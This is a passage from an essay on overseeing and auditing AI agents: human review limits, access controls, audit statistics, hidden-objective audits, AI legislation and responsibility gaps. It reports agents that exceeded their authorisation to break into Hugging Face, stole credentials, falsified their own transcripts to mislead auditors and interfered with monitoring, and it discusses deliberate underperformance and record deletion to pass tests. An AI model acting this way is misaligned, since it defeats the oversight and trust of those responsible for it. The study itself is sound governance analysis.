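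Article 14 covers information and authority well, but it doesn't mention time. A provider could supply an effective stop button to an employer that gives one recruiter 5,000 decisions a day to oversee. Article 26 requires deployers to give overseers the necessary support, and a court could reasonably read that to include enough time. The standard for judging the system comes mostly from its intended purpose, which is little help when the system has set its own purpose.

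### Meaningful human control

Diplomats and campaigners had been calling for "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons without agreeing on what it meant. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a definition that doesn't require anyone to approve each act. They adapted it from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, under which people control what they do if they act from a process that is their own and that responds to reasons. An autonomous system has to meet two conditions:

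- *Tracking*: the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. If those reasons or facts were different, it should behave differently.
- *Tracing*: at least one person involved in designing or operating the system must understand what it can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for what it does.

An agent with an open mandate can meet both. Suppose the maintenance agent considers a price rise but finds it would force several small shops to close. If the company cares about that, and the agent drops the idea for that reason, the agent's behaviour tracks the company's reasons even though nobody reviewed the decision. A manager who approves everything provides less control, because her approvals don't depend on any reason.

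Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face failed the tracking condition, because they recognized the limit on their task and went ahead anyway. The tracing condition is harder to assess, because someone at OpenAI was in charge of the test, but it isn't clear that anyone understood what more than a thousand agents could do working together.

The theory explains the purpose of control better than it explains how a company could check for it. The company could run the same repair 100 times, mentioning in half of the runs that the customer records contain allergy warnings, and see whether the agent deletes the records less often in those runs. That would test one reason, but an agent with an open mandate might need to respond to hundreds, including some that nobody has thought to mention. People's reasons also conflict. The shops want low prices and the company wants revenue, so someone has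 to decide whose reasons the agent should track.

A company can also seem to satisfy the tracing condition by writing a name on a form. But this only identifies someone to blame unless that person understands the system, as the condition requires.

### Does human supervision work?

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Elish, describes human operators who absorb the blame for an automated system's failure, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open while a light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Investigators blamed the operators heavily for misreading the situation. When Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, much of the attention went to the mistakes the pilots made after the autopilot disconnected and left them flying with faulty speed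 readings.

Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the crash, but the software didn't recognise her as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She did look away, but the design was poor because it relied on constant attention from someone who rarely had to intervene.

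Elish chose cases in which supervision had failed, so her cases can't show how often it works. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) draws on broader evidence, comparing 41 policies with research on how people use algorithmic advice. Green concludes that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. They often follow the algorithm when it is wrong and overrule it when it is right, and explanations of its output don't reliably help. He argues that the policies also do harm by making faulty algorithms look acceptable. He would require agencies to produce evidence that their oversight works and submit it for public review before using an algorithm.

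Much of this research concerns predictions that nobody can check when they are made, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Supervision might work better for coding, because a programmer can at least see whether an agent's code runs.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is the largest source of data on this. It covers the company's programming agent, Claude Code, and other companies' uses of its models. Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default, but they could switch on automatic approval. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, used automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of the agent's work), compared with 5% for people who had used it around 10 times.

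Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users stop checking every step and instead intervene when something goes wrong. That's plausible, but an interruption doesn't always mean the user caught a problem. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. None of the most common reasons was clearly that the agent had taken up a task of its own, although some of the corrections may have been for that.

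People were less involved when the agent had more steps to choose. Among tasks that other companies gave Anthropic's models, 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. These figures are approximate because Claude itself classified the data and Anthropic couldn't inspect the underlying records by hand for privacy reasons.

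In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approve 97% of permission requests. That rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are probably harmless. In a more revealing test, which used commands known to be dangerous, human testers caught 143 of 1,053 (13.6%), while an automated classifier blocked 937 (89%), according to the website Hyrax. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

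Anthropic was announcing a product that replaces manual approval, so it had a reason to publish a comparison in which people did worse. Still, the decline during a session is what one would expect from Green's review. Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes. Some of those rejections must be matters of taste, but people apparently read plans before approving them.

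### Reviewing 2,000 actions a day

Suppose the maintenance agent takes 2,000 actions a day and an engineer spends 30 seconds reviewing each one. Reviewing them all would take nearly 17 hours. In an eight-hour day she could review 960 actions at that speed, or all 2,000 if she spent about 14 seconds on each. To spend 30 seconds on every action, the company would need just over two full-time reviewers for this one agent, and the agent might then not be worth using.

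Hiring the reviewers might not help much. If 20 of the 2,000 actions are dangerous and the reviewers do as well as the testers did overall, they will catch about three. If they do only as well as the testers did after 50 requests, they will catch one. A classifier that performed as well as the one in the test would catch about 18. But a classifier can only detect actions that are dangerous in general, so it may block the deletion of a database and still let through a price rise that the company would have hated.

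At Hugging Face, one person would have needed about 583 hours, or more than 14 working weeks, to go through the agents' 70,000 messages and files at 30 seconds each.

Reviewing only the irreversible actions takes much less time. In a sample of 998,481 actions by agents running on its models, Anthropic judged that 0.8% were irreversible. For the maintenance agent, that would be 16 a day. An engineer could spend ten minutes on each and finish in two hours and 40 minutes, though someone would also have to identify the 16. The sample covers many different agents, and nearly half of their actions were in software engineering, so an agent that runs a sales campaign could have a much higher share of irreversible actions.

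### Approving actions, approving goals and limiting access

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's digital regulator, also accepts that continuous human oversight of everything agents do is "impractical at scale". It describes four levels of human involvement. At the strictest level, a person approves every action. At the second, the agent asks before significant steps and the person can take over at any time. At the third, the agent asks only at critical points. At the fourth, nobody has to approve the agent's actions, although someone may audit its work later.

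Approving every action is still worthwhile for a short task or an agent that the company has never used before. A few dozen requests take less than half an hour, and the engineer learns how the agent behaves. Approving every action doesn't suit long tasks where the agent chooses the steps, because she will soon be approving requests out of habit. It suits an open mandate even less, because she can learn little about the agent's task from a single action. She might approve a request to read last month's sales figures without realising that the agent is planning a price rise.

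Limits on access don't depend on anyone paying attention. Both the Singaporean and the joint guidance recommend giving an agent only the access it needs for its task. If the maintenance agent works on a copy of the customer database, it can't delete the real records, whatever it decides to do. IMDA prefers limits that the software enforces to instructions in a prompt, which an agent may bypass or "forget". This preference seems right, since written instructions didn't stop the agents at Hugging Face. Some models have also interfered with monitoring in tests or internal use, which is another reason not to rely on monitoring alone.

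Access limits are the best protection against departures, since they work even if nobody predicted the departure. They are easy to set for a fixed task and fairly easy when the agent chooses its own steps, because an engineer can estimate what a repair will require. They are harder for an open mandate. If the company gives the agent access only to the code, the agent can't change prices, but its mandate is then much narrower than "improve the product". Giving it access to everything it might need would leave hardly any limits.

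If people review only high-impact actions, they need a list of what counts as high-impact. IMDA includes high-stakes and irreversible actions, such as payments and permanent deletions, and unusual behaviour, such as opening a system outside the agent's normal work. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's examples include system resets, outgoing network connections and the deletion of critical records. It adds that people, not the agent, should decide when approval is necessary. Otherwise, an agent that deletes records to pass a test could treat the deletion as routine.

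IMDA describes how Dayos, a company that automates office work, sorted its internal IT requests in this way. Its agent handles 60% of them, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer checks a selection every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer has to approve it. The agent doesn't handle the last 10%, which include security changes. If the maintenance agent's 2,000 daily actions were divided in the same proportions, the middle group would contain 600 actions and take five hours to review at 30 seconds each. If a company sends too much to the middle group, its reviewers will soon be tired again.

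This method suits chosen steps well, because most steps towards an ordinary goal are harmless and the few serious ones are fairly predictable. It would have caught the deletion of the customer records if the company had put deletions on the list and made the software enforce the rule. But it can miss harm that builds up gradually. If the company requires approval for price rises above 5%, an agent with an open mandate could raise prices by 1% a day without approval, and after 30 days they would be about 35% higher.

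Requiring approval for goals deals with that better. The agent would have to propose raising prices before it started, and a manager could refuse, set a ceiling or ask what the shops would think. Even ten proposals a day, at 15 minutes each, would take the manager only two and a half hours. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends comparing an agent's active objectives with an approved baseline before it acts. With an open mandate, the baseline is too vague for this comparison to be much use, but each goal the manager approves makes it more specific.

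Once a person has approved a goal, the agent is working on an authorised task, but it chooses the steps itself. The company loses some of the speed it hoped to gain by letting the agent set its own goals, but the agent can still find work that nobody had thought of. Approving goals can't replace the other methods, because the engineer had approved the goal of fixing the tests and the agent deleted the records anyway.

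When an agent chooses the steps of a task that people set, the company should first limit the agent's access and then add review of high-impact actions. An agent with an open mandate needs both safeguards, plus approval of each new goal. If nobody is available to give approval, the agent should have to wait, and IMDA recommends refusing by default in that situation.

Some organisations avoid the problem by not allowing open mandates. The Singaporean bank OCBC, another of IMDA's examples, has agents that draft memos on where private-banking customers got their wealth. These agents run only when a predefined process triggers them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre goes further and advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Under that advice, the software company's agent probably shouldn't be setting prices or publishing anything about competitors. The rule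 is sensible for a company that can't say who would review those decisions, but many companies will ignore it because it rules out some of the most profitable uses.

Whichever method a company chooses, it should check that its reviewers are still paying attention. IMDA suggests tracking how often they overrule the agent and how quickly they respond, since very few refusals or very fast answers may mean that they approve everything. But reviewers also refuse few requests when the agent behaves well. A company can tell the difference by occasionally adding a fake dangerous request to the queue, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into baggage scans. If a reviewer approves a fake request to delete the customer database, no data is lost, and the company learns that it needs to send that reviewer fewer requests.

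## What can an audit establish when the system chooses its tasks?

A company that puts a fake deletion request in an engineer's queue is carrying out a small audit. It has a standard (she should refuse), collects evidence, and changes something if she approves the request.

An auditor of the maintenance agent could examine its *behaviour*, for example by giving it 1,000 failing tests to repair and counting how often it deletes customer data. She could examine the company's *processes*, and ask who assessed the risks before connecting the agent to the live database. Or she could investigate an *incident*, for example by tracing the missing allergy note back through the records. Passing one of these audits doesn't mean passing the others. An agent may do well in every test at a company that keeps no logs, and careful processes don't guarantee that an agent won't delete data.

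### The steps of an audit

Much of the current thinking about AI audits goes back to *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), by Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google. They borrowed their methods from aerospace, medical devices and finance.

For the deletion, an audit might go like this:

1. *Scope.* The auditor decides to examine the agent's work on the customer database from January to June.
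2. *Criteria.* She collects the engineer's instructions, the company's data policy and the relevant privacy law.
3. *Evidence.* She reads the logs, interviews the engineers and runs some tests of her own.
4. *Finding.* The agent deleted 212 records in March. The policy requires an engineer to approve deletions, and nobody approved these.
5. *Remedy.* The company restores the records and takes away the agent's permission to delete. The auditor comes back later to check.

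Raji and colleagues divide the work a little differently, into scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection, and they want a company's own staff to do it before release. In one of their examples, an imaginary company wants its photo booths to take a picture when the customer smiles. In scoping, the auditors ask what the product is for and which of the company's principles apply to it. In mapping, they find out who is building it and list the ways it could fail, including for autistic customers and people from cultures where smiling isn't expected in formal photographs. They then collect the documents, including a description of the training images, in which about 78% of the people are 45 or younger. The auditors therefore know which customers to test the product on before testing starts.

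An audit under the framework in Raji and colleagues' "Closing the AI Accountability Gap" begins with a list of the product's intended uses. This works for the paper's example, a photo booth that detects smiles, because everyone knows what a photo booth does. If an agent has an open mandate to improve a product, an auditor could list changes to code and perhaps to prices, but she probably wouldn't think to include false accusations against a competitor's founder.

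The auditor can still check limits that apply to any task, such as a ban on entering other companies' systems or on deleting records without approval. But she can't decide in the ordinary way whether raising prices was a good use of the agent's time, because the company never said what would count as an improvement. A finding on that point would be closer to an Athenian assembly's verdict than to an estate auditor's check of the accounts.

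### What 1,000 clean tests show

Suppose an agent departs from its task with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of getting through *n* trials without a departure is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The largest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that gives a clean record a 5% probability. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, this rate is roughly *p* = 3/*n* when the number of audited tasks, *n*, is large. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

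| Trials with no failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures that this allows in 100,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 |

After 1,000 clean trials, the true failure rate could be zero, but it could also be 0.3%, or 300 failures in 100,000 uses. The upper bound is 0.3% because, if the rate were any higher, fewer than 5% of audits like this one would come out clean. This is different from a 95% chance that the rate is below 0.3%.

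Even this modest conclusion requires independent trials, and trials of agents that can communicate with each other aren't independent. At Hugging Face, one agent found login credentials and later worked out how to use a malicious dataset to extract files from the server. METR reports that hundreds of other agents were using the method within hours. An auditor who had tested 1,000 of those agents one at a time, each in isolation, would have learned little about what they would do with a shared message board.

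The bound also holds only if the test tasks resemble the real ones. Suppose the maintenance agent departs from its task in one repair out of 10,000, but in one out of five decisions about prices. The auditor tests it on 1,000 repairs, because the company bought it for repairs, and has about a 90% chance of seeing no failures. The company then gives the agent an open mandate, and 2,000 of its next 100,000 tasks are about prices. It departs from its authority about 10 times in the repairs and 400 times in the pricing decisions, for a total of 410. That is well above the 300 that the audit seemed to allow, even though the auditor calculated the bound correctly.

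The auditor could include some pricing decisions in the test. If she guessed the right proportion, 20 of her 1,000 trials would be about prices, and 20 trials without a failure would show only that the failure rate on them is below roughly 15%. But she would have to know that the agent would take up pricing at all, and under an open mandate the agent decides that after the audit. When people set the tasks, they can at least tell her what they plan to ask for.

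The tasks that matter most may be ones that nobody meant to set, like the impossible exercises that OpenAI's agents received. An audit that used only solvable exercises would have missed the conditions that led to the break-in. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently.

An auditor can get round the sampling problem by examining work that the agent has already done. If the agent completed 50,000 tasks last year and the auditor finds no departures in a random sample of 1,000, then by the rule of three there could still have been up to 150 departures in the whole year. This bound is sound because the sample comes from the tasks the agent actually took up, but it holds only if the logs are complete and the auditor can recognise a departure. It also doesn't apply to next year, when the agent may be doing something else.

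### Looking for aims

Since an auditor can't test every task an agent might choose, she might try to find out what it is aiming for. Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues tried this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), an experiment run largely at Anthropic. They taught a language model about errors in the scoring systems that developers use to train such models, such as giving higher marks to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these errors. It learned the more general aim of doing whatever it believed would score well, and it went on to exploit errors it had never been rewarded for exploiting.

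Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model. Three of them could examine its internal workings and its training data, and all three found the objective. They searched the data, tried to provoke odd behaviour, and used a technique that breaks a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts. The fourth team could only send the model questions and read its answers, as a customer would, and did not find the objective.

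Four teams and one model are too few to estimate a success rate. The difference in access still matters, because Raji and colleagues had observed five years earlier that outside auditors usually see only a model's outputs, while companies protect the training data as a trade secret. Later in 2025, Anthropic tried AI investigators on the same model. A single investigation found the objective about 13% of the time, and pooling many investigations raised this to 42%. AI investigators are useful for a cheap first search, but a company shouldn't rely much on a clean result from them.

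The experiment was also easier than a real audit because the researchers had planted an objective. The teams had something definite to find, and the researchers could tell them afterwards whether they were right. With a commercial model, no one has a known answer to check the findings against.

Evaluators have begun to ask about the aims of commercial models, because a model that deliberately does badly in a test could make every measurement of its abilities worthless. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how, before OpenAI released GPT-5, the evaluators had an AI system review the model's written reasoning. The review helped them conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and it found many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading. But those answers are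 OpenAI's own claims, and the written reasoning is reliable evidence only to the extent that it is complete and honest.

An agent can also acquire an aim after the audit. Some of the agents at Hugging Face dropped their own tasks and worked for the group because of messages they had read that week. An auditor who had examined the model in June might have found that it tended to cooperate with other agents and to persist when a task looked impossible. Those findings would have been useful, but she couldn't have found a plan to attack Hugging Face because no plan existed yet.

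### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident

METR's August 2026 report is the fullest public example of an outside audit after agents set themselves a task. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment, but by their own estimate used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

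The investigators had better evidence than most outside auditors get. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 agent transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning and the contents of the main message board, and nine OpenAI researchers answered their questions. This let them reconstruct the order of events, show that agents had recognised the limits of their assignment, and trace much of the cheating to a mistaken belief about the scoring program. Returning mattered because on the first two visits they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. They had also thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned on the third visit that it was the name of an agent.

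METR checked how complete its evidence was by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agent that wrote each one. From this, METR believes the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. That is about as strong a claim as the method allows, because by the rule of three, a sample of 100 couldn't support a figure much above 97% even if every message had been traceable. Parts of many transcripts were missing, so the investigators could see only a little over 90% of the activity.

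The agents had altered some of the records an audit would rely on. They had found a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another, and METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, over 7% of the total. The examples it found were small, obvious experiments. The investigators reason that if any agent had gone on to falsify its record thoroughly, they would expect to see some attempts in between, and they saw none. This argument is sensible, but it can't rule out tampering good enough to leave no trace. OpenAI has also said that agents had administrator access to the system holding the message board by July 19, the day before OpenAI copied the messages for the investigators.

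The material was far too much for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR says its AI analysts made errors that went unnoticed for some time and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the analyst's write-up didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR didn't catch the analysts in any outright lies, but isn't confident that it would have. It couldn't have done the work in the time available without AI analysts, but another company's model would at least have had no part in the events.

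The investigators couldn't run experiments on the internal model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. They could read the reasons its agents gave for joining in, but they couldn't give the same model solvable exercises and see whether it behaved properly. OpenAI may have had good security reasons for this, but it meant that nobody outside the company could test an explanation of what the model had done.

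OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about which models took part, what their instructions were, and how they behaved, reasoned and worked together. The agreement left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, and how well OpenAI had investigated. The audit covered only June 26 to July 13, so it also left out the message boards that agents had used in May and the break-ins to OpenAI's own systems after July 13. METR therefore audited the agents but not the company, and a court deciding whether OpenAI was careless would mainly need answers to the questions left out.

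OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. METR says that this removed nothing important to its conclusions, except in places it marks. It also acknowledges that some of its drafting and redaction decisions were affected by its need for good relations with AI companies and its wish not to discourage others from inviting investigators in. METR stands by its conclusions, and I see no reason to doubt them, but unlike a tax inspector, it has to consider whether the company will invite it back.

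According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. METR didn't see that report before publication and didn't try to confirm it.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants it to become normal for companies to log such incidents systematically and for independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation. The researchers would ask what motives lay behind the behaviour and how training and deployment had produced them. OpenAI's agreement had excluded the second question.

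### Auditing the company

An audit of processes depends least on knowing the agent's tasks in advance. An auditor who asked OpenAI in June how the warning signs of late May had reached the people in charge might have found a gap in that process without knowing that Hugging Face would be the target.

METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) argues that, for risks from misaligned systems, assessing a whole company at regular intervals is much more promising than assessing one model when it goes on sale. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was never going to go on sale, so an audit tied to a public release would not have covered it.

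An audit of a system that chooses its tasks needs a company, or at least a person, to examine. Nguyen and colleagues turned their theory of unaccountability into 20 questions for auditors and regulators, and applied them to OpenClaw, using its documentation, a security analysis and Scott Shambaugh's account of the attack on him. They found 17 of the 20 conditions that, in their view, make accountability impossible however hard anyone tries. They are right that better audit methods wouldn't have helped Shambaugh much, because the agent's operator was anonymous. But the operator was anonymous because of how people could use the software, and a rule requiring operators to register would change that. Nguyen and colleagues allow for this, since they claim only that accountability is impossible while the arrangement stays as it is.

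### What American law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most capable models to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law also covers models used only inside the company, and developers must send summaries of their risk assessments for that use to the state. They must also describe how they use outside evaluators, but the law doesn't require them to hire an auditor. New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, takes a similar approach.

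Illinois's SB 315 requires an outside audit, which IAPP's *A view from DC* calls the main difference between it and the laws in California and New York. The legislature had passed the bill by early June 2026, and by September *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) counted Illinois among the states with frontier safety laws.

Two Californian bills from 2025 took other routes, and neither would have forced a developer to undergo an audit. SB 813, as introduced, would have let private organisations certify AI models and given developers that volunteered for certification a defence against some injury claims. AB 1405 would have required auditors to register with the state and avoid conflicts of interest.

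The most detailed proposal is federal. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has two levels, both for developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations:

- A *large* developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. It would have to publish a risk framework and hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it follows it.
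- A *very large* developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. A verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department would also assess whether its framework and safeguards are good enough.

A developer's first audit would be due a year after the bill became law or 90 days after the developer reached the threshold, whichever came later. The developer could pay its auditor, but neither could have a financial interest in the other.

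An auditor can check whether a company follows its own framework, including whether it recorded incidents and acted on them, even when its agents choose their own tasks. A company could still follow a poor framework perfectly, though the bill would have the government set minimum requirements. Judging whether the safeguards are good enough is harder. The U.S. House of Representatives' text defines this as ensuring that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, given the likelihood and size of each. Behavioural tests alone can't establish the probability of a catastrophe. To bound the risk at one in a million per use, an organisation would need three million trials without a failure, on tasks like those the agents will choose in practice.

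The bill gives the verifier a reason to be careful, because it could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected and it hadn't pointed out the problem. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that industry objected to an earlier draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and demands for data.

The developer has to apply the framework to all its frontier models, including internal ones, and explain in it how it decides whether to use a model internally. The definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from development, so a test like OpenAI's wouldn't be excluded. But a catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, and the break-in at Hugging Face probably wasn't close to that. It might still have counted as a "critical safety incident", a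 category that includes loss of control of a model, with no minimum amount of harm. The developer has to explain in the framework how it identifies and responds to those incidents. Small departures spread across ten thousand businesses would be much easier to miss than a single break-in.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. At the conference Saxena covered, lead sponsor Jay Obernolte said he hoped for a November hearing. The bill faces the same January deadline as the AI LEAD Act.

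Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act would also help auditors of consumer agents. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, providers would have to keep auditable records in real time, and certification by a recognised body would create a presumption that they had complied. The bill also calls for technical standards for recording what a user has allowed an agent to do and when the user withdrew permission. That record would be especially useful to an auditor, who could use it to tell whether an agent had departed from an open mandate without relying on anyone's memory or the agent's own notes.

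For now, outside audits of the biggest developers depend largely on promises. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord that the Associated Press described as a form of self-policing. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but no court can enforce it. Earlier that month, Anthropic had committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. If an evaluator had been at OpenAI in late May, and the terms of her access had allowed it, she could have asked about the agents' messages six weeks before the attack.

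## Is anyone to blame when nobody chose the harmful task?

Suppose the software company took every sensible precaution. It gave the maintenance agent only a copy of the customer database, required an engineer to approve deletions, and kept backups. While working on some failing tests, the agent still found a way into the live system that nobody had known about, and it destroyed the allergy note and its backups. An audit can reconstruct all of this, and a court might well decide that the company wasn't negligent, but the customer's family will still ask who is to blame.

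To blame someone morally is to judge that they did wrong and had no good excuse. Some philosophers think nobody deserves that judgement for certain acts of machines. They call this a *responsibility gap*.

### Matthias and Sparrow

The term comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). In its usual form, the argument goes like this:

1. A person is to blame for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and had enough control to choose differently.
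2. The makers and users of a learning machine lack that knowledge and control for some of what it does.
3. The machine itself can't be to blame.
4. So for those acts, nobody is.

Matthias defends the first two premises and doesn't argue for the third. He starts from ordinary objects, whose instructions transfer control from the maker to the user. If a candle burns down a house in normal use, the owner is responsible, because everyone knows what candles do, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. A machine that rewrites its own rules while it works can't come with such instructions. Matthias imagines a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an expensive meeting. The lift has changed its own settings since the manufacturer sold it, and it learns by trial and error, so some errors are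 unavoidable.

Robert Sparrow supplied the third premise in 2007, in an article about weapons that choose their own targets. He imagined one that bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. According to *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (Nyholm, 2017), Sparrow argued that the programmers can't fully predict or control the weapon, the commander's orders don't fully determine what it does, and punishing the weapon makes no sense because it can't suffer. Sparrow concluded that armies shouldn't use such weapons, since a just war requires someone to answer for the deaths.

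Matthias's machines all keep to the tasks people gave them. Even the lift that works badly is still carrying passengers. Sparrow's weapon has more freedom, but only within a mission that a commander ordered. If there is a responsibility gap even in these cases, it should be wider for an agent that abandons its task or picks its own.

### Control over what?

The first premise is true, but people can be to blame for things they couldn't control at the time. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but we blame her for getting into the car. Nyholm makes a similar point about a dangerous device that runs on a randomising program. Nobody can predict what it will do, and anyone who knows this and switches it on is responsible for the harm it causes.

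Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, where he accepts that the manufacturer might be responsible for *selling* the lift without proper warnings but calls that a different point. It is different, but it is also more important. Although the manufacturer never chose to strand the executive, it chose to sell lifts that occasionally strand people, and we can ask whether that choice was reasonable.

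Matthias also argues that statistics don't help assign responsibility, because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance doesn't guarantee against errors. But a surgeon may know that 3% of her patients will develop a complication without knowing which ones, and we still judge her by whether the operation was worth the risk. Negligence law treats foreseeability in much the same way.

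One answer is to blame companies for the risk they took rather than for the harm that followed. Suppose 1,000 companies run the same agent with the same precautions, and one company's agent injures a customer. All 1,000 took the same risk, so if it was unreasonable, they are equally to blame for taking it. Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin argue along these lines about the users of self-driving cars. They say only luck separates users whose cars hurt someone from the rest, so all users should share the cost through a tax or compulsory insurance. If the 1,000 companies shared the cost of a $500,000 injury in this way, each would pay $500, and the customer would be compensated without anyone having to decide who, if anyone, did wrong.

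Blaming people for the risk they took works best when the task is fixed, because they can estimate how often the system fails. When a system departs from its task, people are also to blame if they had reason to expect that kind of departure, as OpenAI arguably did by July 2026, or if they were careless about containing the system. This reasoning doesn't justify blaming the careful company with the unknown route into its database. Under an open mandate, the company chose how much freedom to give the agent and is to blame if it gave too much, but that is hard to judge when nobody could list the tasks the agent might take up.

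### Machines under supervision

In February 2016, one of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus in California, and Google admitted some responsibility. That May, a man died when his Tesla, in Autopilot mode, ran into a truck. Tesla said that the customer is "always in control and responsible". Nyholm discusses both crashes and thinks philosophers have been too quick to describe such cars as acting alone.

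Nyholm accepts that a self-driving car is an agent of a kind. It pursues a goal, follows rules, and operates under an authority that can stop it or take over. He therefore sees the car as the junior partner in a collaboration with the people who set its goal and supervise it. In his view, we should look to those people for responsibility, as we would to whoever is in charge of a team. He concludes that there is much less room for responsibility gaps than many philosophers think.

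This argument is persuasive for a fixed task, because the engineer who scheduled the nightly tests set the goal and can cancel them. It mostly holds when the agent chooses its own steps. It is weaker for a departure, because the agent has stopped following the rules and often nobody knows there is anything to stop. The OpenAI agents that gave up their own tasks to help the group were collaborating mainly with each other.

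An open mandate weakens Nyholm's reply in another way, because people no longer set the goals. MJ Rathbun's operator, who told the agent to respond to comments without asking, had given up most of the supervision too. The operator may well be to blame for ceasing to supervise a program with instructions to pick fights, but this is again blame for taking a risk, and the idea of collaboration adds little to it.

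Ordinary people seem to reason in a similar way. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* describes a survey in which participants judged supervisors more responsible, and more deserving of punishment, when the system was supervised than when it was fully autonomous. When it was fully autonomous, they shifted the blame and punishment toward the other parties that the law might hold liable. This shows whom people tend to blame, but not that they are right to do so.

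### Can the machine be to blame?

John Danaher, a legal philosopher, reaches the same answer as Sparrow by a different argument. According to *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, a reply to Nyholm, Danaher thinks robots are unsuitable targets for blame because they lack beliefs, desires and sensitivity to moral reasons.

Some of the agents at Hugging Face wrote that the attack was outside their authorisation and carried on, which at least resembles knowing a reason to stop and ignoring it. But recognising a rule isn't the same as caring about it. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the AI agent MJ Rathbun posted an apology and then went straight back to submitting code to other projects. We would call that apology insincere if it came from a person, but it isn't clear whether software can be sincere or insincere.

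Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) takes a more relaxed view, treating responsibility as a flexible set of practices, some of which we can extend to machines. We can object to what a machine did and correct it, much as we do with people who aren't fully responsible for themselves. Cranefield and Oren are working towards something similar when they ask how software agents could account for their conduct to one another and improve as a result. An agent that explained why it deleted a record, and then stopped deleting records, would be very useful, but the customer's family would probably not feel that anyone had answered to them. Tigard's reply applies to self-set tasks as well as fixed ones, but it succeeds because it requires less than blame.

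### Does a gap do any harm?

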